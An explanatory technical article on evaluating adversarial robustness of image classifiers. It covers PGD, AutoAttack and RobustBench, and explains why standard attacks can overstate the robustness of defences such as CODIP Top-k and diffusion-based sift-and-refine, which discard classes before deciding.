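# Adaptive attacks on adversarial defences that filter classes before classifying

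## Adversarial robustness and how it is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Ordinary training gives these networks almost no robustness. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to 0.00% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

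Researchers have written thousands of papers on adversarial robustness, many of them proposing defences. Some defences classify in two stages. A class filter keeps the k classes that look most probable, and a slower, more robust second stage chooses among them.

image → class filter (keeps k classes, discards the rest) → second stage (picks one of the k) → answer

If an attacker makes the filter discard the true class, the attack succeeds whatever the second stage does. Whether a published robustness figure accounts for such attacks depends on how robustness was measured.

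### Scores, limits and adversarial examples

A classifier returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The k classes with the highest logits form the top-k set. Suppose the logits for a picture of a cat are 6.1 for cat, 5.8 for dog, 3.0 for deer and lower for every other class. The prediction is cat, and the top-2 set contains cat and dog. A small change to the picture that raises the dog logit to 6.3 makes the prediction wrong, but cat is still in the top-2 set.

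*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. Take an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c, a distance measure d between images, and a limit ε. An adversarial example is a valid image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε for which some class other than c has the highest logit. Such an image counts as adversarial whether c ranks second or last.

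The threat model states what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. Most papers measure the change with one of two distances. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the limits at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10 and the related hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100, with colour values running from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, it uses an L-infinity limit of 4/255. These limits come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true class of the picture should not change.

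A robustness figure means little without its threat model, because the two limits allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Changing each value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Under the L2 limit, an attacker can change a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity limit forbids.

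Evaluations commonly assume that the attacker has white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model, including its weights. Such an attacker can compute how any change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs.

### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse of white-box attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an image. The most common loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Training adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

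1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Take a step in that direction. Under an L-infinity limit, every value moves up or down by the same step size.
4. If the result lies outside the limit, replace it with the nearest point inside (the projection).
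5. Repeat for a set number of iterations.

For the L-infinity case, the update is x(t+1) = P(x(t) + η · sign ∇L(x(t))), where L is the loss, η is the step size and P is the projection.

The most durable defence, adversarial training, uses the same procedure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it as one optimisation nested inside another. The inner one searches for the permitted change to an image that raises the loss most, and the outer one adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. In practice, the developer replaces each training image with its attacked version and then takes an ordinary training step. The paper uses Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, to argue that this step is in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even though the worst change itself shifts as the weights change. This holds provided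 that the functions are continuously differentiable and the inner search has found a true maximum.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit, and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100. Defences that add other components usually start from an adversarially trained network, called the base classifier.

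### Why a measured figure is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every permitted change. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly under these distance limits is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images on which the attack fails.

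A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, because anyone can feed it the altered picture and see the wrong answer. If an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist in a part of the permitted region that the search never reached. Measured robustness on the tested images can therefore be too high but never too low, and a weaker attack makes the defence look better. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change can alter the answer on certain images. The share of images they can certify is often far below the share that is actually robust.

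The RobustBench documentation includes a demonstration in which an adversarially trained model classifies 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack. Under a simple PGD attack it classifies 29 correctly, for a robust accuracy of 58%. A stronger variant of PGD leaves 27 correct, and the same variant with a different loss leaves 26, or 52%. At least three of the images that withstood the first attack were therefore not robust. Fifty images are too few to rate the model, but the drop from 58% to 52% is due to the change of attack, since the model was the same in every run.

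PGD can also fail much more badly when a classifier is extremely confident. The probability of the true class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. Croce and Hein showed it on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing all its logits by a constant. This doesn't change any predictions, so the model is exactly as robust as before, but PGD went from ineffective to reasonably accurate.

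### AutoAttack

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence typically chose and tuned the attacks on it themselves. Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could report inflated robustness figures. To address this, they introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. The software's documentation, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), gives the standard version as follows:

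1. Untargeted APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run. APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the limit ε. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, and it then resumes from the best point found. "Untargeted" means that any wrong class will do.
2. Targeted APGD with the DLR loss, for 9 target classes. DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", a loss that rescaling the logits leaves unchanged. Each run pushes the image towards one particular wrong class.
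3. Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also for 9 target classes. It looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true class and the target.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries. This is a black-box attack that proceeds by random search and uses only the scores that the model returns, so masked gradients do not hinder it.

The three white-box attacks run for 100 iterations at a time. Each attack receives only the images that earlier attacks failed to break, and an image counts as robust if none of the four attacks breaks it.

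The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein preferred targeted versions partly to save computation, since untargeted FAB needs a gradient for every class at each iteration, and partly because they worked better. Outside MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, targeted APGD with the DLR loss beat the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons.

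Croce and Hein supported the case for a suite of attacks without tuning by running AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. The suite needs several attacks because one can miss a weakness that another finds. For one defence, robust accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under targeted APGD with the DLR loss.

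These results explain why AutoAttack became the standard so quickly. It requires a manageable amount of compute, and two laboratories that run it on the same model get comparable numbers, which don't depend on anyone's skill or goodwill in tuning. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimal test for a new defence and expressly not as the ultimate attack, although some later users have assumed they claimed more.

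It also makes assumptions about the model. The software needs a function that takes images with values between 0 and 1 and returns logits, so a defence that chooses its answer another way must supply other scores instead. Three of the four attacks need informative gradients. The standard version assumes the same image always produces the same output, while a separate version for models with a random component averages gradients over repeated passes. All four attacks count as successful once the top prediction is wrong.

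### RobustBench and its rules

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack in 2020, with a public leaderboard and a "Model Zoo" of downloadable robust networks. The maintainers evaluate the models themselves, except for temporary entries, which use submitted figures and are marked as unverified. They admit only classifiers that in general have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and contain no optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming more robust. They acknowledge that these restrictions bias the leaderboard, but accept this to get reliable results.

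The ban on optimisation loops matters for two-stage defences because the second stage can be adaptive. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) distinguishes static defences, whose inputs and parameters stay fixed when they classify, from adaptive test-time defences, which change the input or the parameters for each image, for instance by running an optimisation. A defence with an adaptive second stage falls outside the class of models for which RobustBench's maintainers consider AutoAttack reliable, even if the software runs on it without errors.

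Even within the rules, the maintainers do not treat AutoAttack's result as final. The software prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the white-box attacks achieved, since a black-box attack should not outperform attacks with full knowledge of the model. They added the warning after a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack, and then to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. The leaderboard therefore has one column for the AutoAttack result and another for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has reached.

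RobustBench remains the common reference. Bunzel drew on 186 of its models in July 2026. The 98 for CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity limit average 53.44% robust accuracy, and the 38 for CIFAR-100 average 32.12%. The top CIFAR-10 model seems to depend on which accuracy figure is used. Bunzel uses AutoAttack figures and ranks MeanSparse first with 75.28%, while the RobustBench documentation gives it 73.10% and ranks it second, behind a model at 73.71%. Neither source explains the difference. But the documentation gives the "best known" figure rather than the AutoAttack one for three older models, so a further attack probably lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by about two points and moved it to second place.

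### Adaptive attacks and transfer attacks

An adaptive attack is an attack designed for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. (This use of "adaptive" is unrelated to "adaptive" test-time defences.) The attacker finds the step on which the defence depends and writes a loss or a search procedure to target it. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that had passed standard tests. They take time and skill, and their results are harder to compare because each attack is different. RobustBench's maintainers regard them as a complement to AutoAttack and invite outsiders to submit them.

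In a transfer attack, the attacker ignores the defence, computes the altered image on one model and then shows it to another. This works because adversarial examples often fool models other than the one they were computed on. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes its use against masked gradients, where the attacker computes the example on a surrogate model of their own that has usable gradients. Croce and colleagues found that examples transfer strongly from one robust network to another, but poorly from robust networks to ordinary ones.

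Researchers also test defences with transfer attacks, sometimes without using the term. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that match images with text, generates the attack before applying the defence, so the attack does not take the defence into account. The equivalent test for a two-stage defence attacks the base classifier alone, then passes the resulting images through the filter and the second stage. If the images fool the full defence, the failure is real, but if they do not, the test shows only that the defence withstands images made to fool the base classifier.

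## Defences that discard classes before they decide

An ordinary classifier computes all its logits in one pass, so a thousand classes take hardly more computation than ten. Some robust decision rules do separate work for each class, so their running time grows with the number of classes. Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification*, timed two such rules using the same network architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their own defence, CODIP, took 126 times as long as ordinary classification with ten classes and 1,017 times as long with a hundred. For DRQ (decision region quantification), an earlier defence that examines the classifier's decisions in the neighbourhood of the image, the figure rose from 1,441 to 14,128. Neither was practical in full on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

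A class filter removes most of this work, because the expensive rule then runs only on the classes that the filter keeps.

### CODIP

CODIP stands for "conditional transformation and distance-based prediction". It rests on a hypothesis about attacked images. An adversarial change is usually too small to alter what a picture shows, so a cat that the classifier labels "dog" still looks like a cat. Turning the picture into a clear cat should then take a small change, and turning it into a clear dog a large one. CODIP makes one changed copy of the image for each class and predicts the class that needed the smallest change. It uses only the base classifier f and needs no further training. For an image x and a class i, the procedure is:

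1. Start with no change: T = 0.
2. Compute the loss CE(f(x + T), i) + γ‖T‖². The first term is the cross-entropy towards class i, which is low when the classifier gives that class a high probability. The second is the squared L2 size of the change, multiplied by a constant γ.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to T, rescale it to length 1, and move T a distance α in the opposite direction.
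4. Clip the result so that every colour value stays in the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been M steps in all. Blau and colleagues use M = 30.
6. Record the final distance, ‖T‖.

After doing this for every class, CODIP returns the class with the shortest distance.

The procedure resembles a PGD attack aimed at a chosen class, except that a penalty replaces the hard limit on the size of the change. Without the penalty, the steps could turn the image into any member of class i. Even if class i were the true class, such as cat, the steps might produce a completely different cat, and the distance would not indicate the original's class.

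Every step has the same length α, so the distances differ mainly because some paths double back. The penalty has no gradient at T = 0, so the first step follows the cross-entropy alone. As T grows, the penalty pulls T back more strongly, while the cross-entropy's pull weakens as the probability of class i approaches 1. T stops growing roughly where the two pulls balance. If the image already resembles class i, they balance early and the distance stays short.

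The step size, α, also gives the user a control that adversarial training lacks. Blau and colleagues report that, without retraining, the user can raise α to favour accuracy on attacked images or lower it to favour accuracy on unaltered ones.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

CODIP would not work on an ordinarily trained network. An invisible change to a picture can make such a network assign it to almost any class, so all the distances would be tiny and their order would mean little. The method needs a network for which changing a picture towards the class "dog" makes it look more like a dog.

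Adversarially trained networks have this property, known as perceptually aligned gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) explain that if someone adjusts an image's pixels to maximise an adversarially trained network's score for a target class, the resulting image resembles that class. With an ordinary convolutional network, the result is generally a grainy version of the original picture. Kaur and colleagues found the same effect in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. They took this as support for the idea that aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers.

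The reason for this is less clear. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) describes the mechanism as unsettled and proposes an explanation based on "off-manifold robustness", which roughly means robustness to changes that move an image away from the set of natural-looking pictures. It also notes that the gradients of robust classifiers look much like the output of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

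The link between aligned gradients and robustness seems to run in both directions. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers with an objective that directly rewards aligned gradients, which made them significantly more robust. (Ganz and Elad also helped develop CODIP.) But aligned gradients do not guarantee much robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found them in networks that were not highly robust, because their adversarial training had allowed only small changes to the inputs. A base classifier can therefore have gradients good enough for CODIP's transformations while its ranking of the classes remains easy to disturb, which matters when that ranking decides which classes CODIP considers.

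### CODIP Top-k

The filtered version, CODIP Top-k, changes one line of the algorithm. The base classifier first computes class probabilities for the input image, and CODIP then transforms the image only towards the k most probable classes. Blau and colleagues use k = 10 for CIFAR-100 and for Flowers, a dataset of about a hundred kinds of flower, and k = 20 for ImageNet.

With 1,000 classes and 30 steps per class, full CODIP takes 30,000 gradient steps per image. With k = 10 it would take 300, and with k = 20, the value Blau and colleagues chose, it takes 600. They measured the following run times on one graphics card, processing one image at a time. Each figure is a multiple of the base classifier's run time.

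| Dataset and network | All classes | k = 20 | k = 10 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 126 | – | – | 119 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1,017 | 205 | 123 | 112 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | not feasible | 133 | 90 | 90 |

On CIFAR-100, going from all classes to k = 10 cuts the number of gradient steps 10-fold and the time about 8-fold. Halving k from there saves only 9% of the time, and on ImageNet it saves none. This is probably because a graphics card can process several classes at once but must run the 30 steps for each class in sequence. A gradient step takes about as long as three ordinary passes through the network, so 30 steps in sequence take about as long as 90 passes, which is the ImageNet figure.

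A small k still saves memory. For the CIFAR-100 network in the table, the card could hold a batch of 280 images with k = 5, compared with 12 with all classes. But on ImageNet, doubling k from 10 to 20 adds less than half to the run time, so a defender worried about attacks on the filter could use a larger k than the number of gradient steps suggests.

The filter was meant to speed up the defence, but on CIFAR-100 the filtered version was also slightly more accurate than the full one in most tests. Blau and colleagues suggest that transformations towards irrelevant classes add noise, since any of them may be short by chance, and that the filter removes this noise. They add that the benefit depends on the true class being consistently in the top-k set.

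An attacker can try to push the true class out of the top k. If k = 2 and a small change to the cat picture from the previous section raises both the dog and deer logits above the cat logit, CODIP Top-2 computes distances only for dog and deer and returns the class with the shorter one. It never computes the distance to cat, which might have been the shortest. Blau and colleagues were aware of this danger and tested a dedicated top-k attack in an appendix.

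CODIP was too slow to run on ImageNet without its filter, so all of its published ImageNet results are for the filtered version. Users therefore cannot avoid this risk on ImageNet by switching the filter off.

### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion classifiers, a very different kind of defence, also require a lot of computation. A diffusion model is a network that learns to recover images from noisy versions, usually to generate new pictures. Many accept a class label as a hint. The model should remove noise more accurately with the right label than with a wrong one, and a diffusion classifier uses this difference to classify the image.

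Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, built a defence on this idea. Their classifier adds random noise ε to the image x at noise level t, which gives a noisy image x(t). For each class y, the network predicts the noise from x(t), t and y. The loss for the class is the average squared error over all noise levels:

L(y) = average over t of w(t) · ‖predicted noise(x(t), t, y) − ε‖²

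Here w(t) is a weight for each noise level. The classifier picks the class with the lowest loss as its estimate of the most probable class. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem makes the probability of a class given the image proportional to the probability of the image given the class, and −L(y) approximates the logarithm of the latter. The estimated probability of class y is therefore exp(−L(y)) divided by the sum of exp(−L) over all classes. Predicting the noise is equivalent to reconstructing the clean image, up to a weighting, so other papers call L(y) a reconstruction loss.

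Diffusion classifiers are very robust in theory. Chen and colleagues derived the form of an ideal diffusion model, one with the lowest possible loss on both the training and the test images, and measured 100% robust accuracy for the corresponding classifier. Their trained classifier reached 35.94% on 512 CIFAR-10 images under the L-infinity limit of 8/255. They raised this to 75.67% by first adjusting each input slightly to make it more probable under the diffusion model. The ideal result is therefore a poor guide to how a real diffusion classifier will perform.

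A diffusion classifier with K classes and T noise levels has to run the network K × T times per image. For 1,000 classes and 100 noise levels, that is 100,000 runs.

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of runs to T without discarding any class. They changed the network's last layer to predict the noise for all K classes at once, so every class still gets a full score. The drawback of this "multi-head" model is that developers can no longer use an existing diffusion model as it is. Chen and colleagues trained theirs for 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set.

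### Sift-and-refine

A follow-up paper from the same group avoids the extra training by filtering instead. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, call their algorithm sift-and-refine. It works as follows:

1. Begin with all classes as candidates.
2. At one noise level, compute the reconstruction loss for every remaining candidate.
3. Find the lowest of these losses and remove every class whose loss exceeds it by a set threshold or more.
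4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at a few more noise levels. This is the sifting.
5. Give every removed class an infinite loss. For the remaining classes, reset the loss to zero and add up new losses over a larger set of noise levels. This is the refining.
6. Return the class with the lowest total.

The number of classes the algorithm keeps after the first round varies by image, whereas CODIP Top-k keeps a fixed number. The algorithm keeps few classes if one fits far better than all the others, but many if many fit about equally well, in which case the image takes longer to classify.

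Each sifting round uses only the losses from its own noise level, so a single bad result can eliminate a class. The paper's defence reduces this risk by giving the network the same noisy image for every class, so that no class gets an easier or harder sample by chance. On CIFAR-10, this allowed the classifier to use as few as 8 noise levels without losing accuracy.

Chen and colleagues needed to save computation because they wanted certificates, which require the classifier to process many noisy copies of each image. They estimated that certifying one ImageNet image at a reduced size of 64 × 64 pixels would take about 100 million runs of the network without the filter, or roughly 35 days on one graphics card. With sift-and-refine it takes about 28 hours, around a third of the time they give for the best earlier method. These estimates do not show whether a certificate remains valid when a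 filter has removed classes.

The paper also describes a variant that keeps a fixed number of classes at each stage, which makes it a closer relative of CODIP Top-k. In one example with 1,000 classes, it computes losses at 2 noise levels and keeps the best 400 classes. After 3 more levels it keeps 80, after 20 more it keeps 40, and it uses a final 25 levels to choose the answer. The total is

1,000 × 2 + 400 × 3 + 80 × 20 + 40 × 25 = 5,800 runs,

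compared with 50,000 for all classes at all 50 levels.

Chen and colleagues list this variant among the techniques that did not help. They tried 16 schedules, whose accuracy ranged from 54.10% to 59.18%. The schedule with the most runs, 8,000, reached only 56.05%, while the best needed 5,700. They concluded that the first pass can use very few noise levels as long as it keeps many classes. Losses estimated from so few noise levels are accurate enough to rule out very unlikely classes but too noisy to pick a short list.

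### Coarse-to-fine classifiers

A coarse-to-fine classifier filters classes by group. It first assigns the image to a group of related labels, such as "pets" or "vehicles", and then chooses a label within that group. The groups can come from an existing hierarchy, such as the one in CIFAR-100, which sorts its hundred classes into 20 groups of five. A defence could score the 20 groups with little computation and then run a computationally intensive rule on just five classes.

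In the strict form, the first stage commits to one group, and the answer is the best label in that group. A softer form gives each group a probability and combines the two stages:

P(label | image) = P(group | image) × P(label | group, image)

Here no label disappears entirely. If the first stage gives "pets" a probability of 0.3 and "vehicles" 0.7, "cat" can still win. For example, if the second stage gives "cat" 0.9 among the pets and no vehicle more than 0.3, "cat" scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, while the vehicles score at most 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. But the second stage must now run on every group, or at least every group with a substantial probability, which uses up much of the saved computation. Some designs compromise by keeping the two or three most probable groups.

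Grouping classes changes which mistakes the first stage can make. If cats and dogs are in the same group, confusing them in the first stage does no harm because the second stage can still correct it, but confusing a cat with a truck removes all the pet classes at once.

### How the filters differ

| | CODIP Top-k | Sift-and-refine | Coarse-to-fine, strict form |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the filter reads | The base classifier's class probabilities | The diffusion model's loss for each class at a few noise levels | A score for each group of labels |
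| Which classes survive | The k most probable | Those within a threshold of the best in every round | Those in the chosen group |
| Does it share weights with the second stage? | Yes, entirely | Yes, entirely | Depends on the design |
| Can a discarded class return? | No | No | No |

An attacker has to meet a different condition to make each filter discard the true class. For CODIP Top-k, at least k wrong classes (20 on ImageNet) have to rank above the true class. For sift-and-refine, one wrong class has to beat it by the threshold in a single round. For the strict coarse-to-fine form, one wrong group has to rank first. These conditions alone don't show which filter is hardest to fool in practice, because that also depends on how far a permitted change to the input can move the scores.

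Sharing weights between the filter and the classifier makes a defence simpler to build and the filter easier to study. In CODIP Top-k, the filter is the base classifier applied once to the unmodified input, so an attacker with white-box access can compute its exact gradients without going through any of the 30 transformation steps. The sift-and-refine filter is harder to attack directly because its losses depend on random noise. It may discard different classes for the same image on different runs, so an attack has to work for most draws of the noise. If a coarse-to-fine defence uses a separate network for its first stage, an evaluator has to test that network too, since adversarial training of the second stage doesn't protect it.

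CODIP Top-k and sift-and-refine both return the best of the surviving classes, even when all of them fit the input badly. A long distance to every surviving class, or a high loss for each, could be a sign that the filter has discarded the correct class, but neither algorithm has a step to reconsider the classes it removed.

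## Why a standard attack can stop too early

A defence with a class filter misclassifies an altered image only when the filter discards the true class, or when the filter keeps it but the second stage picks another.

These two cases limit how robust the whole defence can be. Standard attacks don't directly target either case, because they are designed only to make a classifier's top prediction wrong.

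### The ceiling on robust accuracy

Take an image with true class c, and consider all the altered versions of it that the threat model permits. The attacker needs only one version that leads to a wrong answer. This sorts the test images into three groups:

1. Images with at least one permitted version on which the filter discards c.
2. Images on which c survives the filter in every permitted version, but with at least one version on which the second stage picks another class.
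3. Images that the defence classifies correctly in every permitted version.

The third group is the defence's robust accuracy. The second and third groups together are the images whose true class always stays in the top-k set, and their share is the robust top-k accuracy, R(k). Since the third group is only part of this total,

robust accuracy of the defence ≤ R(k).

The two sides are equal only if the second group is empty, that is, if the second stage picks the true class whenever an attacker cannot make the filter discard it.

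For k = 1, R(1) is the ordinary robust accuracy of the base classifier. Subtracting it from both sides gives the most that the second stage can add:

gain over the base classifier ≤ R(k) − R(1).

The right-hand side is the share of images on which an attacker can push the true class out of first place but not out of the top k. A second stage can correct the prediction only on these images. If the attacker can push the true class out of the top k, the second stage never receives it, and if the attacker cannot push it out of first place, the base classifier was already right.

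With k = 1, the filter passes on a single class, so the defence always returns the base classifier's prediction and gains nothing. If k equals the number of classes, the filter discards nothing. R(k) is then 100%, so the ceiling imposes no limit and every error comes from the second stage. R(k) never falls as k grows, because each top-k set contains all the smaller ones.

A larger k raises the ceiling but also gives the second stage more wrong classes to choose from, so a higher ceiling does not guarantee a better defence. The unfiltered version of CODIP has a ceiling of 100%, yet it did slightly worse than the filtered version in most CIFAR-100 tests.

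Blau and colleagues report that, on ImageNet, CODIP with k = 20 raises the accuracy of an attacked ResNet-50 from 30.85% to 45.75% at an L2 limit of 3.0, and from 10.35% to 34.0% at a limit of 6.0. CODIP chooses only among the base classifier's top 20 classes. If 34.0% is the true worst case, the base classifier must therefore keep the correct class in its top 20 under every permitted change on at least 34% of the images, though it keeps that class in first place on at most 10.35%. This is possible, but testing it requires an attack that tries to push the correct class out of the top 20.

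Such an attack does not need to run the second stage. The full defence misclassifies every image on which the attack succeeds, so the measured top-k accuracy is an upper bound on the defence's robust accuracy.

The same reasoning applies to other filters if "stays in the top-k set" is replaced with "survives the filter". For a strict coarse-to-fine classifier, accuracy under attack cannot exceed the share of images whose group the first stage always gets right. A standard attack that only turns "cat" into "dog" does not test this limit, because both classes are in the same group.

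### What the standard losses reward

The top-k margin is the true class's logit minus the k-th highest logit among the wrong classes. The prediction is wrong when the top-1 margin falls below zero. The true class leaves the top-k set only when the top-k margin falls below zero, because k wrong classes then rank above it. The top-k margin is never smaller than the top-1 margin, so removing the true class from the set is at least as hard as making the prediction wrong.

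AutoAttack's first attack maximises the cross-entropy,

CE = −log p(c) = −s(c) + log Σ exp(s(j)),

where p(i) is the probability that the classifier gives to class i, and the sum runs over all classes. The derivative of this loss shows how strongly it pushes each logit. It pushes the true class down with strength 1 − p(c), and it pushes each rival i up with strength p(i). The upward pushes add up to the downward one, but the rivals share them in proportion to their probabilities. A rival that is already ahead gets most of the push.

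Cross-entropy is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the true class is still in the top-k set. When k rivals rank above the true class, its probability must be below 1/(k + 1), so the loss must exceed log(k + 1). For k = 3, this is about 1.39. But a high loss does not imply that the class has left the set. Consider two outcomes for an image with five classes:

- The true class has a logit of 2.9 and the rivals have 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 and 0. The true class ranks fourth, so a top-3 filter discards it. The cross-entropy is 1.55.
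- The true class has a logit of 3.0 and the rivals have 6.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0. The true class ranks second and survives. The cross-entropy is 3.08.

If a permitted change can produce either outcome, an attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the second. More iterations or a better optimiser would not help, because the attack has already met its objective.

The DLR loss compares the true class with its strongest rival. Writing s[1], s[2], s[3] and so on for the logits in descending order, Croce and Hein define it as

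DLR = −(s(c) − highest rival logit) / (s[1] − s[3]).

The numerator of the loss is the top-1 margin. The denominator cancels out the scale of the logits, but it also lets the attack raise the loss by widening the gap between the first- and third-ranked classes while the prediction is still correct. Croce and Hein intended this because it favours images on which two classes are nearly tied and the rest trail behind, so the prediction is close to changing. To beat a filter with k = 3, however, the attacker has to bring the trailing classes up.

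Once the prediction is wrong, DLR keeps pushing the true class from second place towards third. While the true class is third, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the loss is exactly 1 whatever the logits are, and its gradient is zero. An attack on a top-3 filter would therefore have no gradient to follow at third place, though it must push the true class to fourth to succeed.

The standard version of AutoAttack avoids this plateau by using the targeted form of the loss, with a chosen rival t:

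targeted DLR = −(s(c) − s(t)) / (s[1] − (s[3] + s[4])/2).

This loss rewards raising one target class above the true class. AutoAttack repeats the attack with nine different targets, but each run starts again from the original image. Even if every run succeeds, the attack may not produce any image on which all nine targets rank above the true class.

An attack can become better at changing the prediction by doing the opposite of what defeating a filter requires. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) combines the two losses, starting with cross-entropy and continuing with DLR. On a CIFAR-100 network, its best variant lowered robust accuracy to 38.94%, compared with 39.59% for ordinary untargeted DLR and 38.81% for the targeted attack, which took nearly six times as long. In its first few steps, the variant pushes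 the image away from whichever class currently ranks tenth, which widens the gap between the true class and one of the rivals that an attacker would need to promote to defeat a top-10 filter. The paper reports only top-1 accuracy, so the effect on the top-k set is unknown, and its ranking of attacks may not hold for filters.

### An example with five classes

Suppose a defence keeps k = 3 of five classes, and an attack on its base classifier changes the logits as shown below. The last column gives the push from cross-entropy on each logit at the end of the attack.

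| Class | Logit before | Logit after | Push from cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 5.0 | 3.9 | −0.71 |
| Rival A | 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.58 |
| Rival B | 2.5 | 2.6 | +0.079 |
| Rival C | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.048 |
| Rival D | 0 | 0 | +0.006 |

The attack has succeeded by the usual definition, because A now has the highest logit. But the top-3 set also contains the true class, ranked second, and B, ranked third, so the second stage can still choose the true class.

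To change the prediction, the attack had to close the top-1 margin of 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0. To make the filter discard the true class, it would have had to close the top-3 margin of 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0. When the attack stopped, 3.9 − 2.1 = 1.8 of that margin remained.

Continuing with cross-entropy would help only partly. The loss pushes A up about twelve times as hard as C (0.58 against 0.048), although A is already above the true class and the filter attack still needs C to overtake the true class. The ratio was about seven to one at the start and grows as A pulls ahead, so a shrinking share of the upward push goes to C.

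Because of their denominators, the DLR losses can also push down classes other than the true one. At the start, untargeted DLR pushes A up with strength 0.40 but pushes B down with strength 0.16. Targeted DLR, aimed at A, pushes B and C down with strength 0.07 each. It pushes them up only after A has overtaken the true class, and even then it pushes A more than four times as hard.

The attack may still remove the true class by chance. Cross-entropy pushes the true class down harder than it pushes any rival up. The top-3 margin shrank by 1.2, and 1.1 of that came from the fall in the true class's logit. If the limit leaves enough room, the true class may drop below C even if C's logit does not rise.

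An attacker changes pixels and cannot set each logit separately. Similar classes often respond to the same features, so a change that makes a picture look more like one breed of dog may also raise the logits of several other breeds. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, and an attack towards one of them might push 20 classes above the true one. But if the picture shows a dog and the attack moves it towards "truck", the logits of the other breeds may fall along with that of the true breed, leaving the true breed in second place. The loss formulas do not determine how often each outcome occurs, so it has to be measured.

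### When AutoAttack moves on

AutoAttack drops an image from its later attacks once one attack has broken it. It counts an image as broken when the class with the highest logit differs from the true label, regardless of how low the true class ranks.

Stopping after the first successful attack makes sense for an ordinary classifier, because further attacks on the image could not change the result. They could change it for a defence that filters classes first. The first attack might leave the true class in second place when a later one would have pushed it out of the top k, but AutoAttack never runs the later attack on that image.

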